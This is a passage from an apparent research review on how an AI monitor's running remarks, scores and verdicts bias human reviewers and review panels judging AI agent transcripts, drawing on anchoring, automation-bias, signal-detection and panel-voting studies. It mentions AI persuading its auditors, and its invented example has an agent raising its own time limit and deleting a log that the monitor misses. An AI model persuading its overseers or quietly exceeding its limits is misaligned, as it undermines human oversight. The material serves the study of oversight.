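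The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Those who had the tool made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. In the original contest, it answered almost instantly with messages that averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, the result doesn't show which mattered more. It suggests that a long rationale full of facts could be more persuasive than a short one, though the AI still matched champion debaters with messages of about 51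 words.

In another part of the study, AI raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers did. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with bad aims could use such abilities on the people who audit them, but their experiments did not test this.

The effect should be weaker when a monitor comments to a reviewer than it was in these conversations. The researchers instructed their AI to persuade, whereas developers normally instruct a monitor to assess. The AI could also answer objections, over a median of six exchanges, but a monitor that only leaves written comments can't. Most importantly, a reviewer can check the comments against the transcript. Someone forming an opinion about a policy has no such record to consult, and the question may have no correct answer.

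An experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, came closer to professional review. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, 50 analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an invented advice programme for farmers. The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers secretly assigned each agent a randomly chosen option to argue for and told it not to distort the data.

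The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for its option changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and only 6% of the time when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their decisions, and 15% said where the arguments came from.

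The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the agents influenced trained people, but it isn't evidence of over-reliance, because neither option was wrong. Since every agent argued its case, we also can't tell how much of the influence came from the arguments and how much from knowing what the agent preferred. Unlike reviewers reading a finished transcript, the analysts also depended on the agent to carry out the work.

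The agents had much less effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the programme to every farm, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured another approach. With so few analysts, that gap could easily arise by chance. The researchers suggested that the effect was smaller because the final recommendation depended more on the numerical results and on a threshold set for the programme. A review panel might get some of the same protection by writing down in advance exactly what counts as a violation.

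### Remarks that arrive while the reviewer is still reading

Running remarks can shape a reviewer's view from the start, whereas a reviewer who reaches a remark at the end of a transcript has read everything and probably has a view already. Suppose the monitor writes beside message 40 that the agent "seems to be looking for a way around its limits". When the reviewer gets to message 95, where the agent opens a settings file, she may see a second attempt to get around them. Without the earlier remark, she might have seen an agent checking its settings.

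Repeated remarks add to the problem. If the monitor comments again at messages 95 and 212, Ana seems to have three pieces of evidence, but the later remarks may merely follow from the first. Suppose one transcript in ten contains a violation, and a remark of this kind is three times as likely when there is a violation as when there isn't. One remark should raise Ana's estimate from 10% to 25%, and three independent remarks should raise it to 75%. If the second and third only repeat the first, she should stay at 25%, but she can't tell from the screen whether they do.

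Running remarks also help in a long transcript, because they direct attention to a passage while the reviewer still has its context in mind. Experiments are needed to show whether this benefit outweighs the risk, and the closest existing one involved neither AI nor written remarks.

Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011), in *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, studied "the worm", a line that some broadcasters run across the screen during a debate to show how a small group of undecided voters is reacting. The researchers invited 150 students to watch the last British election debate of 2010 live, in two lecture theatres, and told them it was a memory experiment. One of the researchers controlled the worm, and software altered it to favour Gordon Brown, the prime minister, in one room and Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader, in the other. When the favoured man spoke, the line rose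 25% more steeply and fell 25% less steeply than the researcher's version.

Afterwards, the students said who had won, putting their party preferences aside.

| Judged the winner | Worm favoured Brown | Worm favoured Clegg |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Brown | 47% | 9% |
| Nick Clegg | 35% | 79% |
| David Cameron | 13% | 4% |

The worm also affected whom the students preferred as prime minister and how they intended to vote. Their earlier preferences were a better predictor than the worm of whom they thought had won, but the worm had a strong effect of its own. Only 13% were sure that someone had manipulated it, and the pattern was the same among students who had suspected nothing.

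The effect is very large, but the estimate is probably less certain than one from 150 independent participants would be. Each version of the worm was shown in only one room, where students could hear one another laugh or groan, so their answers were not fully independent. The study shows that a continuous signal can change how people judge what they are watching. No group saw the same ratings only at the end, so we can't tell whether a continuous signal has more effect than a final score.

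Several other differences limit how far this result applies to monitors. The worm supposedly showed how other voters felt, and people may conform to a crowd in ways they wouldn't to a machine. It came with no reasons, and "who won?" has no answer that a viewer could look up. On the other hand, the students had a stake in the election and opinions about the candidates, which should have made them harder to sway than a reviewer who opens a transcript with no view.

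Davis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used clips from a televised singing contest. A negative audience graph lowered viewers' ratings of the performance, but a positive graph did not raise them compared with a neutral one. If written remarks work the same way, a monitor that comments mainly on possible problems would bias reviewers toward harsher judgments.

Step-by-step remarks from a machine can also change how people see identical behaviour. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) describes an experiment in which 149 people watched virtual robots carry out the same actions while "thinking out loud" in different ways. One robot gave reasons, another only announced its moves, and a third recited numbers about its current state. People with and without a background in AI trusted the numbers too much, even when they didn't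 know what the numbers meant. The robots were describing their own actions, whereas a monitor comments on another system's, but the result is still a reason for caution about a monitor that attaches a confidence score to every step.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested live feedback about another AI's conduct. Participants talked to an AI that steered them toward particular choices, and some received warnings during the conversation. Those without help followed the steered recommendation 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who received immediate feedback with no extra step to make them think first. In one scenario, half of the unaided participants chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who received this feedback. No other kind of help significantly reduced compliance.

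These participants were users making their own choices, and the warnings were about steering that was really happening. None of the studies of running signals described above tested how people reviewing AI outputs respond to a running remark that is wrong. The feedback made participants less likely to do what the AI was steering them towards, but not measurably better at flagging the manipulation.

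## Why does commentary change a reviewer's judgement?

Ben changed his vote after reading "violation, 90% confident", but we can't tell why from the vote alone. The number may have raised his own estimate, or he may have wanted to avoid rereading 400 messages. The remark may have kept his attention on message 212, led him to see a guilty motive behind an innocent-looking edit, or made him accept weaker evidence than he normally would. These causes lead to different mistakes, so it matters which of them affected him.

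Participants in the experiments on these routes solved word puzzles, reviewed code, marked schoolwork, or compared faces and fingerprints. None of them read a monitor's remarks on an AI agent's transcript. But most saw a judgement that supposedly came from a machine before giving their own, as a reviewer using a monitor does.

### Anchoring on a score

If anchoring affects reviewers, their severity ratings will move toward the monitor's score of 8, even among reviewers who think 8 is too high. A score of 3 on the same transcript would lower their ratings. Unlike sensible use of advice, anchoring should also occur when the score carries no information.

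People can fail to fully correct a number even when it is plainly wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, next to a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, worth 8, and others saw one, worth 2, so they could find the right mark by counting. The teachers' own marks were still wrong by between 1.4 and 1.9 points on average, compared with 3 points for the mark they were shown.

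Goulas and colleagues attribute this to strong anchoring. That is plausible, but no teacher marked the work without seeing a 5. Five is also the middle of the scale, so teachers who dislike giving very high or very low marks would have produced much the same pattern. Some may also have thought that a pupil with one correct answer deserved something for trying.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested anchoring more cleanly by showing AI judges a "previous score" drawn at random from below the passing mark before they scored outputs from 0 to 5. The judges did not know the score was random, and the paper concludes that such scores compromise a judge's independence. This isn't evidence about people, but it matters to them if one monitor reads another's score before commenting, because reviewers may then mistake the second monitor's comment for an independent opinion.

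A machine's answer may influence people even when they are told to disregard it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Labels from a fictitious algorithm were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and undecided for the rest. Participants followed the labels even when told to ignore them. This looks more like an involuntary response than a decision to defer. However, the labels were right three times as often as they were wrong, so some participants may have realized they were useful and deliberately disobeyed the instruction.

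### Saving effort

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It predicts that Ben won't go back to message 212, because agreeing is quicker than checking, and that he will be most inclined to agree when he has forty more transcripts to review. It also predicts that he will accept some wrong remarks about easy transcripts, where a quick look would have shown him the mistake.

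People do accept wrong advice on easy tasks. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants classified images made up of dark and light cells, and made almost no mistakes on most of them. An AI gave some participants wrong advice about images with a 40/60 split between the two colours. People had most reason to feel unsure about these images, because a 40/60 split is harder to judge than 80/20, but those who had the AI's advice made more errors on them than unaided people did.

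People can know that an AI makes mistakes and still fail to catch them. In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 81.6% of the participants who had received no warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results. Those who had noticed errors guessed that about a fifth of its recommendations were wrong. Participants who had accepted more of the biased advice tended to find the AI more helpful (a correlation of 0.43). They may have accepted the advice because they thought the AI was helpful, or called it helpful because they had relied on it.

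If reviewers rely on commentary to save effort, they should rely on it more under time pressure, and the face-matching paper found that time pressure did increase people's reliance on automation. But saving time can't be the whole explanation, since the people who fact-checked Gemini's sentences took longer when they saw the AI checker's output. They may have spent the extra time reading the argument for the verdict instead of testing the verdict, and so could have missed the checker's errors despite the extra work.

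### Attention to flagged passages

Suppose the agent in the invented case also deleted a log file at message 330, and the monitor missed it. A remark about message 212 should make reviewers more likely to notice the time limit and less likely to notice the deleted log. Checking how well reviewers judged the monitor's remarks would not reveal the second effect, since no remark mentions message 330.

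Software developers who receive an AI's review before writing their own seem to focus on the code it highlights. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code unaided, starting from a review by ChatGPT, or starting from a review that the researchers wrote to cover every major problem and presented as ChatGPT's. The developers kept 89% of the issues in the reviews they were given and concentrated on the lines those reviews highlighted. With ChatGPT's own reviews, they reported more trivial problems than when unaided, but did not report a greater number of severe ones. According to the summary of this experiment in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the AI's reviews did not save time or make the developers more confident.

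This is close to a reviewer's situation, because code and transcripts are both long documents that could have a problem anywhere. However, the researchers say only that developers *potentially* overlooked other areas. They have better evidence of where developers looked than of what the developers missed as a result.

A study of fingerprint examiners measured the misses too. A computer can search a database for prints similar to one from a crime scene and return a ranked list. An examiner then compares each print on the list with the one from the scene, one at a time. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the ranking affects the examiner. The full results are in an earlier report to the US Department of Justice, Dror and Wertheim's *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on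 Accuracy and Reliability* (2011).

The researchers gave 23 working examiners lists of 10 or 20 candidates for each of 160 prints, a total of 55,200 comparisons. In each list, they put the true match first, near the top, near the bottom or last, or left it out. The examiners thought this was ordinary casework. That is rare in such experiments and makes the results more convincing.

Examiners spent longer on the true match when it was listed first than when the same print appeared further down. Overall, though, they missed it about equally often when it was first (26.2%) and when it was last (26.3%). The ranking mattered mainly in short comparisons, where examiners made more mistakes, particularly if the match was not at the top. Hurrying may have caused some of these errors, but the researchers could not establish this because they did not control how long anyone looked.

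The examiners also declared 49 false matches, which clustered in the first two positions even after the researchers removed 37 that might have been slips of the mouse. The computer's ranking could explain this without any bias, because it puts the most similar prints at the top. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners sometimes chose a wrong print near the top although the true match was lower in the same list, but an examiner who had failed to recognise the true match would still be more likely to pick a close lookalike. Their second experiment is better evidence, because they shuffled some of the lists so that a high rank no longer meant a close resemblance. False matches still clustered near the top, although the analysis pooled shuffled and unshuffled lists and included only 31 errors.

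The same project also offers evidence on anchoring, because the computer printed a similarity score next to each candidate. Stretching or compressing the range of the scores had weaker and less consistent effects than changing the candidates' rank. Experts may be less influenced by a number than by the order in which they see items. If so, sorting a review panel's queue by the monitor's suspicion scores could lead reviewers to spend less time on transcripts near the end, even if they never saw the scores.

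### A guilty reading of an ambiguous act

The monitor wrote that the agent "raised its own time limit so that a slow experiment could finish". It could have written that the agent changed a value in a settings file from 3,600 to 7,200. Both remarks might be accurate, but the first adds a purpose. If this kind of framing influences reviewers, two panels each given a different version would agree about what the agent did but disagree about why. They should disagree most where the transcript supports either reading, and hardly at all where the agent had written down its reason.

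The nearest evidence shows that commentary has more effect on ambiguous cases, though there appears to be no published experiment that varied only the ambiguity. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that an algorithm's verdict on whether two faces matched swayed people more when masks hid part of the face. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers given a deliberately ambiguous labelling task moved toward a language model's suggested labels, though the paper suggests that specialists might resist better. When people screened health proposals, GPT-4's reasons affected their decisions only if it had failed a proposal on a subjective criterion.

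All three results fit the framing account, but they would also occur if reviewers were weighing the commentary sensibly. The formula for the best weight of advice implies that people should give advice more weight in hard cases if their own judgement is less reliable there. To show that framing distorts judgement, an experiment would need to compare two remarks that contain the same facts and differ only in the motive attributed to the agent.

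### A lower standard of evidence

Commentary could leave a reviewer's eye for violations as good as ever and still make her readier to call something a violation. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, measures the two separately. Let H be the share of bad outputs that a reviewer flags and F the share of harmless ones that she flags. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

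criterion: c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

where z is the inverse normal function, which turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. It gives 0 for a share of 0.50, 0.84 for 0.80 and −0.84 for 0.20. A reviewer who flags harmless outputs as often as bad ones has a d′ of 0, since she can't tell them apart. A c of 0 means that she misses bad outputs at the same rate as she flags harmless ones. Below 0, she needs less evidence to flag something, and above 0 she needs more.

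Suppose Ana flags 80% of bad outputs and 20% of harmless ones without the monitor's commentary. Her d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and her c is 0. When she can see the commentary, she flags 90% of bad outputs and 34% of harmless ones. Now z(H) is 1.28 and z(F) is −0.41, so d′ is 1.69 and c is −0.43. She tells bad outputs from harmless ones as well as before, but she wrongly flags 14 more of every 100 harmless outputs.

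This does more harm when violations are rare. If 100 of 1,000 transcripts contained a violation, Ana would catch 10 more violations but wrongly flag 126 more harmless transcripts, and her overall accuracy would fall from 80% to 68.4%. The change would be worth making only if missing a violation were at least 12.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless transcript. If half the transcripts contained violations, her accuracy would fall only to 78%. An organisation that tested commentary on equal numbers of good and bad outputs could therefore easily overlook the problem.

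Lowering the criterion after a flag can be correct. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes how an ideal decision-maker would use an alarm that is sometimes wrong. She should demand less evidence after an alarm and more when the system stays silent. Suppose one transcript in ten contains a violation and both kinds of error are equally bad. Without a monitor, the evidence in the transcript should favour a violation by more than nine to one before she votes for it. If six in ten flagged transcripts contain a violation, she should vote for a violation in a flagged transcript even when its evidence leans slightly against one, by anything less than three to two. A lower criterion is therefore a bias only when it falls further than the monitor's record justifies.

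In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) removed any such justification by using labels that carried no information. They recruited 376 volunteers and analysed the answers of 343. The volunteers rated on a seven-point scale whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some saw no labels. The rest saw a label beside each pair, "same person" or "different people", which was supposedly the decision of a computer or of another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half.

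| Label | Judged "same" when same | Judged "same" when different | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels shifted the criterion in both directions, but the differences in sensitivity were small enough to be chance. Howard and colleagues take this as evidence against an earlier theory that labels distract people from the faces, because distraction should have made people worse at telling faces apart. A modest loss of sensitivity after a "same person" label is still possible.

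Their argument also does not apply to long documents. A viewer can take in two faces at a glance, so a label can't draw attention away from either one. In a 400-message transcript, however, a remark can focus all of a reviewer's attention on one message without making her any worse at judging that message.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether the way an AI's help was presented changed participants' criterion. The 290 participants, all lay people in the UK, saw sets of 16 words, some included to mislead, and judged whether a particular theme was present. The researchers prepared the AI's answers in advance so that 70% were right, and assigned each participant to one of five conditions.

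| What participants saw | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| No AI | (baseline) |
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and uncertainty cues | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09, not significant |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the conditions, but the criterion was lower when participants saw a recommendation. It was lowest when the recommendation came with an explanation, which fits the evidence that explaining a verdict makes it more influential. Participants who saw only a recommendation were the fastest, taking 28.9 seconds per puzzle, compared with 48.5 seconds for those who explored the evidence without a recommendation.

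Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but that label is debatable because people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a criterion (c) of about 1.16. Even the largest fall in c left them reluctant. Depending on how often a theme was present, moving c closer to zero might have been an improvement. Exploring the evidence may also have lowered the criterion, since the estimated fall was 0.09 with a standard error of 0.06.

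Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion was no different. The paper concludes that experts are as susceptible to the recommendations as novices. That goes a little beyond the data, because none of the participants were professionals. A more direct test would compare how much the recommendations changed the judgments of more and less knowledgeable people.

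### Which routes the experiments can separate

The measured criterion can shift even if nobody's standard of evidence changes, because reviewers may sometimes just copy the label. Without labels, volunteers in the face-matching experiment answered "same" for 70% of matching pairs and 19% of non-matching pairs. If they had copied the label on 7% of pairs and judged the rest as they would have without it, those rates would have been 72% and 25% when the label said "same person", and 65% and 18% when it said "different people". The real rates were almost identical to these.

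So the results fit a small shift in everyone's standard, but they fit occasional copying about as well. The word-puzzle results also fit both explanations. Because those participants seldom said that a theme was present, copying would have changed more of their answers from "no" to "yes" than from "yes" to "no". If a participant said "present" for 30% of real themes and 4% of false ones, copying one recommendation in ten would lower their c by about 0.18, close to the fall that a bare recommendation produced.

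On a panel, reviewers who had lowered their standard would wrongly flag borderline transcripts but still reject an absurd remark, whereas reviewers who copied the commentary would also accept some absurd remarks. Anchoring is just as hard to isolate when reviewers see the verdict and the number together, because both push the vote the same way.

Misdirected attention is easier to identify because it affects where people look, how long they look and what they miss in unflagged passages. The fingerprint study found effects on how long examiners looked and, to some extent, on what they missed. It could not establish whether examiners tried less hard further down the list or looked in a different way. Automation bias and misdirected attention may often be the same event in practice, since a reviewer who wants to save effort will naturally stop at the passage the monitor flagged.

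### Distrust, and who is said to have spoken

Some reviewers give an AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that an AI's predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information.

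That second mistake is like counting a monitor's repeated remarks as separate evidence. If Ana's vote and the monitor's comment are both based on the edit at message 212, treating the monitor's agreement as independent evidence would make her too sure of her vote, even if she thinks poorly of the monitor.

Detailed commentary might also make a reviewer too skeptical. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as the overseers, sets out two rival predictions about recommendations that come with a long record of the steps behind them. The record might be convincing and make errors harder to catch, which would lower sensitivity. Or each extra step might give the overseer something else to doubt, so that it rejects more correct work. A human reviewer who reacted in the second way would be overcorrecting. Ana, for example, could dismiss a true violation because of one clumsy sentence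 in a careful rationale.

Reviewers' reactions also depend on whether they think the commentary comes from a person or an AI. The Greek teachers all saw the same wrong mark, but Goulas and colleagues randomly attributed it to a human colleague or to an AI. When the mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the correct one if the source was a colleague, and 1.6 points if it was an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, which the paper's headline figure of 22% is based on. When the mark was too high, the attributed source made no detectable difference.

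The label's effect is much smaller than the error that remained under either label, but it could matter for monitoring, where a false accusation against an agent resembles a mark that is too low. If reviewers behaved like these teachers, they would be slightly more likely to let a false accusation stand when it came from a monitor than when it came from a colleague.

It is less clear why the teachers did this. The paper's explanation is that a harsh AI seems competent, and it estimates that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect. But the teachers rated ability after they had given their marks, so their ratings may partly justify those marks. The paper also reports that teachers in both scenarios rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

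Labels from a computer and from a human swayed the face-matching volunteers equally, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than said they distrusted a computer's. How much people say they trust a source may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

A label can also change what reviewers look for. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants (37.5%) applied different criteria to code labelled as written by a language model. Those who trusted AI expected fewer logical errors and concentrated on readability and consistency. One test manager with six years' experience paid little attention to such code unless there was time to spare. Those who distrusted AI searched it for logical errors that automated tests might have missed. The study labelled the code itself rather than comments on it, but labelling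 a comment as a monitor's could plausibly have a similar effect, leading some reviewers to read a passage less carefully and others more carefully.

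## What happens when a whole panel reads the same remarks?

Commentary can make every member of a panel more accurate and still make the panel's majority less accurate. A majority vote corrects reviewers' mistakes when they err on different transcripts, but not when most of them take the same mistake from a remark. Whether commentary helps or hurts the panel's accuracy depends on how good the monitor and the reviewers are, and on how often the reviewers adopt the monitor's verdict without checking.

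Much of the case that shared remarks affect a whole panel is arithmetic. In the closest experiment, groups of five crowdworkers voted on labels that a language model had suggested, but the members of each group never met. Other evidence comes from sports judges who saw one another's scores and from groups who discussed an algorithm's predictions.

### Why five reviewers usually beat one

Suppose each of the five reviewers in the invented case is right 80% of the time about whether an agent broke a rule. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that learning that Ben has misjudged a transcript tells us nothing about whether Ana has. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are. If p is the chance that one reviewer is right,

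majority's accuracy = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where the terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five are right. With p = 0.8, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine judgements, majority voting works well only when the voters do better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. The paper adds that social influence can make correlated errors worse.

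Real people tend to get the same items wrong even without a monitor's remarks to read, partly because some items are hard for everyone. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed thousands of people's judgements of images, emotions in video clips, and future events. Three people judging the same clip or event were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. For images, they were all wrong 39 times as often.

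Forecasters on the same team could see each other's forecasts. Three teammates were all wrong 1.21 times as often as three forecasters from different teams, after allowing for question difficulty and forecasters' skill. Forecasters who had only their training in common shared no extra errors. People may not have been assigned to teams at random, so something else about teammates could explain the difference, but it is what we would expect if shared information leads people to make the same mistakes.

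### How the monitor's verdict changes the vote

Now suppose all five reviewers see the verdict of a monitor that is right 85% of the time. Each reviewer adopts the verdict with probability 0.4, regardless of their own judgment, and those who ignore it are right 80% of the time. When the monitor is right, a reviewer is right with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. When it is wrong, only a reviewer who ignores it can be right, so the probability is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

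| | Without remarks | With remarks |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer is right | 80% | 82% |
| Majority is right | 94.2% | 90.7% |
| Majority is right where the monitor is right | 94.2% | 98.6% |
| Majority is right where the monitor is wrong | 94.2% | 46.3% |
| All five agree | 33% | 46% |

The monitor's remarks can help the panel only a little on the transcripts the monitor judged correctly, because the majority was already right about nearly all of them. On the other 15%, the panel's accuracy falls by half. Its verdicts are also unanimous more often, which makes the panel look more reliable.

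Adding reviewers would not solve the problem. A large enough panel that didn't see the monitor's remarks would be right almost every time. Reviewers who read the remarks are each wrong slightly more than half the time on cases the monitor gets wrong, so a very large panel of them would nearly always side with the monitor and match its 85% accuracy.

The example assumes that only two verdicts are possible and that each reviewer decides separately whether to adopt the monitor's verdict. It also assumes that the reviewers' own errors are independent of each other and of the monitor's errors. Changing the numbers or the assumptions can shrink the loss, remove it or turn it into a gain.

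| Change to the example | Majority without remarks | Majority with remarks |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 94.2% | 90.7% |
| Monitor is right 95% of the time | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| Reviewers are right 70% of the time | 83.7% | 86.6% |
| Reviewers adopt the verdict 10% of the time | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Reviewers adopt it 51% of the time when it is right, 27% when it is wrong | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| Reviewers are right only 60% of the time where the monitor errs, but still 80% overall | 92.3% | 88.1% |

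With everything else unchanged, the remarks help a single reviewer if the monitor is right more than 80% of the time, but they help the panel only if it is right more than 91.7% of the time. If the monitor's accuracy is between those two figures, an organisation that tested the remarks on individual reviewers would find a benefit, adopt them, and make its panels worse. The remarks also help panels whose reviewers are each right less than about 74% of the time on their own.

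The fifth row matters most because its adoption rates would reproduce the results of real fact-checkers who saw an AI's evidence, rationale and verdict on Gemini's sentences. These fact-checkers followed the AI more readily when it was right. If reviewers were as selective, each would improve from 80% to 85%, but the panel would gain nothing. The large loss in the main example therefore depends on reviewers adopting right and wrong verdicts equally often.

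The last row relaxes the assumption least likely to hold, that people's own errors are independent of the monitor's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judged each case separately and a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled any disagreement. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People evidently tend to make the same mistakes as an AI even without seeing its answer.

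Overall, the separate judgements were right 4.45 percentage points more often than one person who had the AI's advice. Some of that gain may come from the second person rather than from independence, because the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Where the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than a person with advice, so keeping people's judgements independent doesn't guarantee that they will catch a monitor's errors.

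### Trainees who gained from shared advice

A hospital experiment shows that shared advice can greatly help a panel. In *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 336 medical trainees in China classified 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. The AI was right about 25 of them. The trainees all worked alone, but the researchers then formed every possible trio within each experimental group and counted its majority vote.

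Among trainees who had trained without the AI, individual accuracy rose from 67.8% without its help during the task to 75.5% with it. The trios' accuracy rose more, from 70.5% to 82.6%. He and colleagues also calculated how much accuracy the trios lost because their members made the same mistakes. This loss, which they call the dependence penalty, was 5.1 percentage points without the AI and 2.3 with it.

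These trainees resemble the weaker reviewers in the table, who had the most to gain. Their unaided trios were barely better than individuals, so their errors had little independence for the AI to reduce. They also disagreed with the AI about two-thirds of the time when it was wrong, so the trios could outvote many of its errors. Evaluators who were already right 80% of the time, and who erred on different transcripts, would have less room to improve and could lose more accuracy as a panel.

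Another group used the AI only in training and then judged the scans without it. Their accuracy was 71.0%, higher than that of trainees who had never used it, but their dependence penalty was slightly higher, at 6.4 points. They may have learned the same misleading cues from the AI and continued to rely on them without it. The forecasters who received the same training showed no such effect, but they had not learned from a machine's annotations of individual cases.

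### Judges who see one another's scores

Some sports tell judges their colleagues' scores after each performance, and experiments have tested whether this makes panels conform. In *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping*, Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues (2006) divided 27 certified judges into panels of up to five and had every panel score the same 30 filmed routines. During the first 15, judges on some panels saw their colleagues' scores after each routine. Scores within these panels were closer together than scores within panels that received no feedback.

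The judges stopped conforming when the researchers withdrew the feedback for the last 15 routines. Boen and colleagues infer that the judges had conformed to avoid standing out, not because they had learned anything from each other's scores.

In a very similar experiment with 23 certified gymnastics judges, panel members who saw one another's scores again conformed, but this time they kept conforming after the feedback stopped. This suggests that the judges were unsure how to score the vaults and had treated their colleagues' scores as information about the right standard.

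The right fix for a review panel depends on why its reviewers follow the monitor. Private voting should return reviewers to their own views if they conform to avoid standing out, but those who have learned the monitor's standard will still apply it. If an organisation checked for bias by having the same people review some transcripts without commentary, their votes could still reflect hundreds of remarks they had read earlier.

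Judo is closer to the monitor's case in that a single verdict comes first. The referee announces a score, and two judges of lower status must publicly correct it if they disagree. *Judges in judo conform to the referee* reports that this arrangement makes the judges conform. A reviewer who sees "violation" before voting is in a similar position, since voting "no violation" means correcting a judgement already on the record.

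All these judges were responding to people, and closer scores are not necessarily worse. The samples were also small. Judges on the same panel influence one another, so 27 judges in panels of five amount to only about six independent groups.

### What discussion adds

Discussion could undo much of the damage in the example. If Ana tells the others that the number in message 212 is a download timeout, four people who had adopted the monitor's verdict can check it themselves. But a panel can also start its discussion from the monitor's verdict and stay close to it.

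*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that groups were more likely than individuals to follow an AI, whether it was right or wrong. In the experiment, 326 people recruited online predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with the help of COMPAS, an algorithm that several US states have used for this purpose. Some worked alone, while others had to reach a consensus in a chatroom. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly from that of individuals, but when groups overruled a wrong prediction, they were more confident in their decision than individuals who did the same.

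In the chat logs, members used the algorithm's prediction as a starting point for their own opinions and as a tiebreaker when they couldn't agree. The effect of tiebreaking depends on whether members have already seen the verdict. In the five-reviewer example, suppose the panel follows the monitor whenever the vote is 3–2. If the reviewers vote before seeing its verdict, the panel's accuracy rises from 94.2% to 95.5%, because the monitor is right 85% of the time and a 3–2 majority only 80%. If they have already read the remarks, accuracy falls from 90.7% to 87.4%. The monitor's verdict then counts twice, once in the reviewers' votes and again in settling the 3–2 split.

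Chiang and colleagues also found that groups whose members had more varied styles of thinking relied less on the AI but were no more accurate.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about groups. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, they conclude that teams relied on AI less than individuals did, and that talking to peers improved performance more than anything else. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that answered 13 of them correctly. Everyone first answered alone. Then 22 students consulted the AI individually, while the rest worked in six teams of four, some of which discussed each puzzle before they saw the AI's answer. Six teams are too few to show whether discussing the puzzle first was better.

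The two experiments' results may differ because their tasks do. A student who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the AI's answer is wrong, but nobody in a chatroom can prove that a defendant will not reoffend, so it is hard to argue people out of the algorithm's prediction. If so, discussion should correct a monitor's mistake about what a setting controls more reliably than its mistake about whether an agent meant to deceive.

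Professionals who meet to decide real cases might use an algorithm better than either set of volunteers. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, suggests that team decision-making may have contributed to its algorithm's success, but it could not compare teams with individuals, so this is a conjecture.

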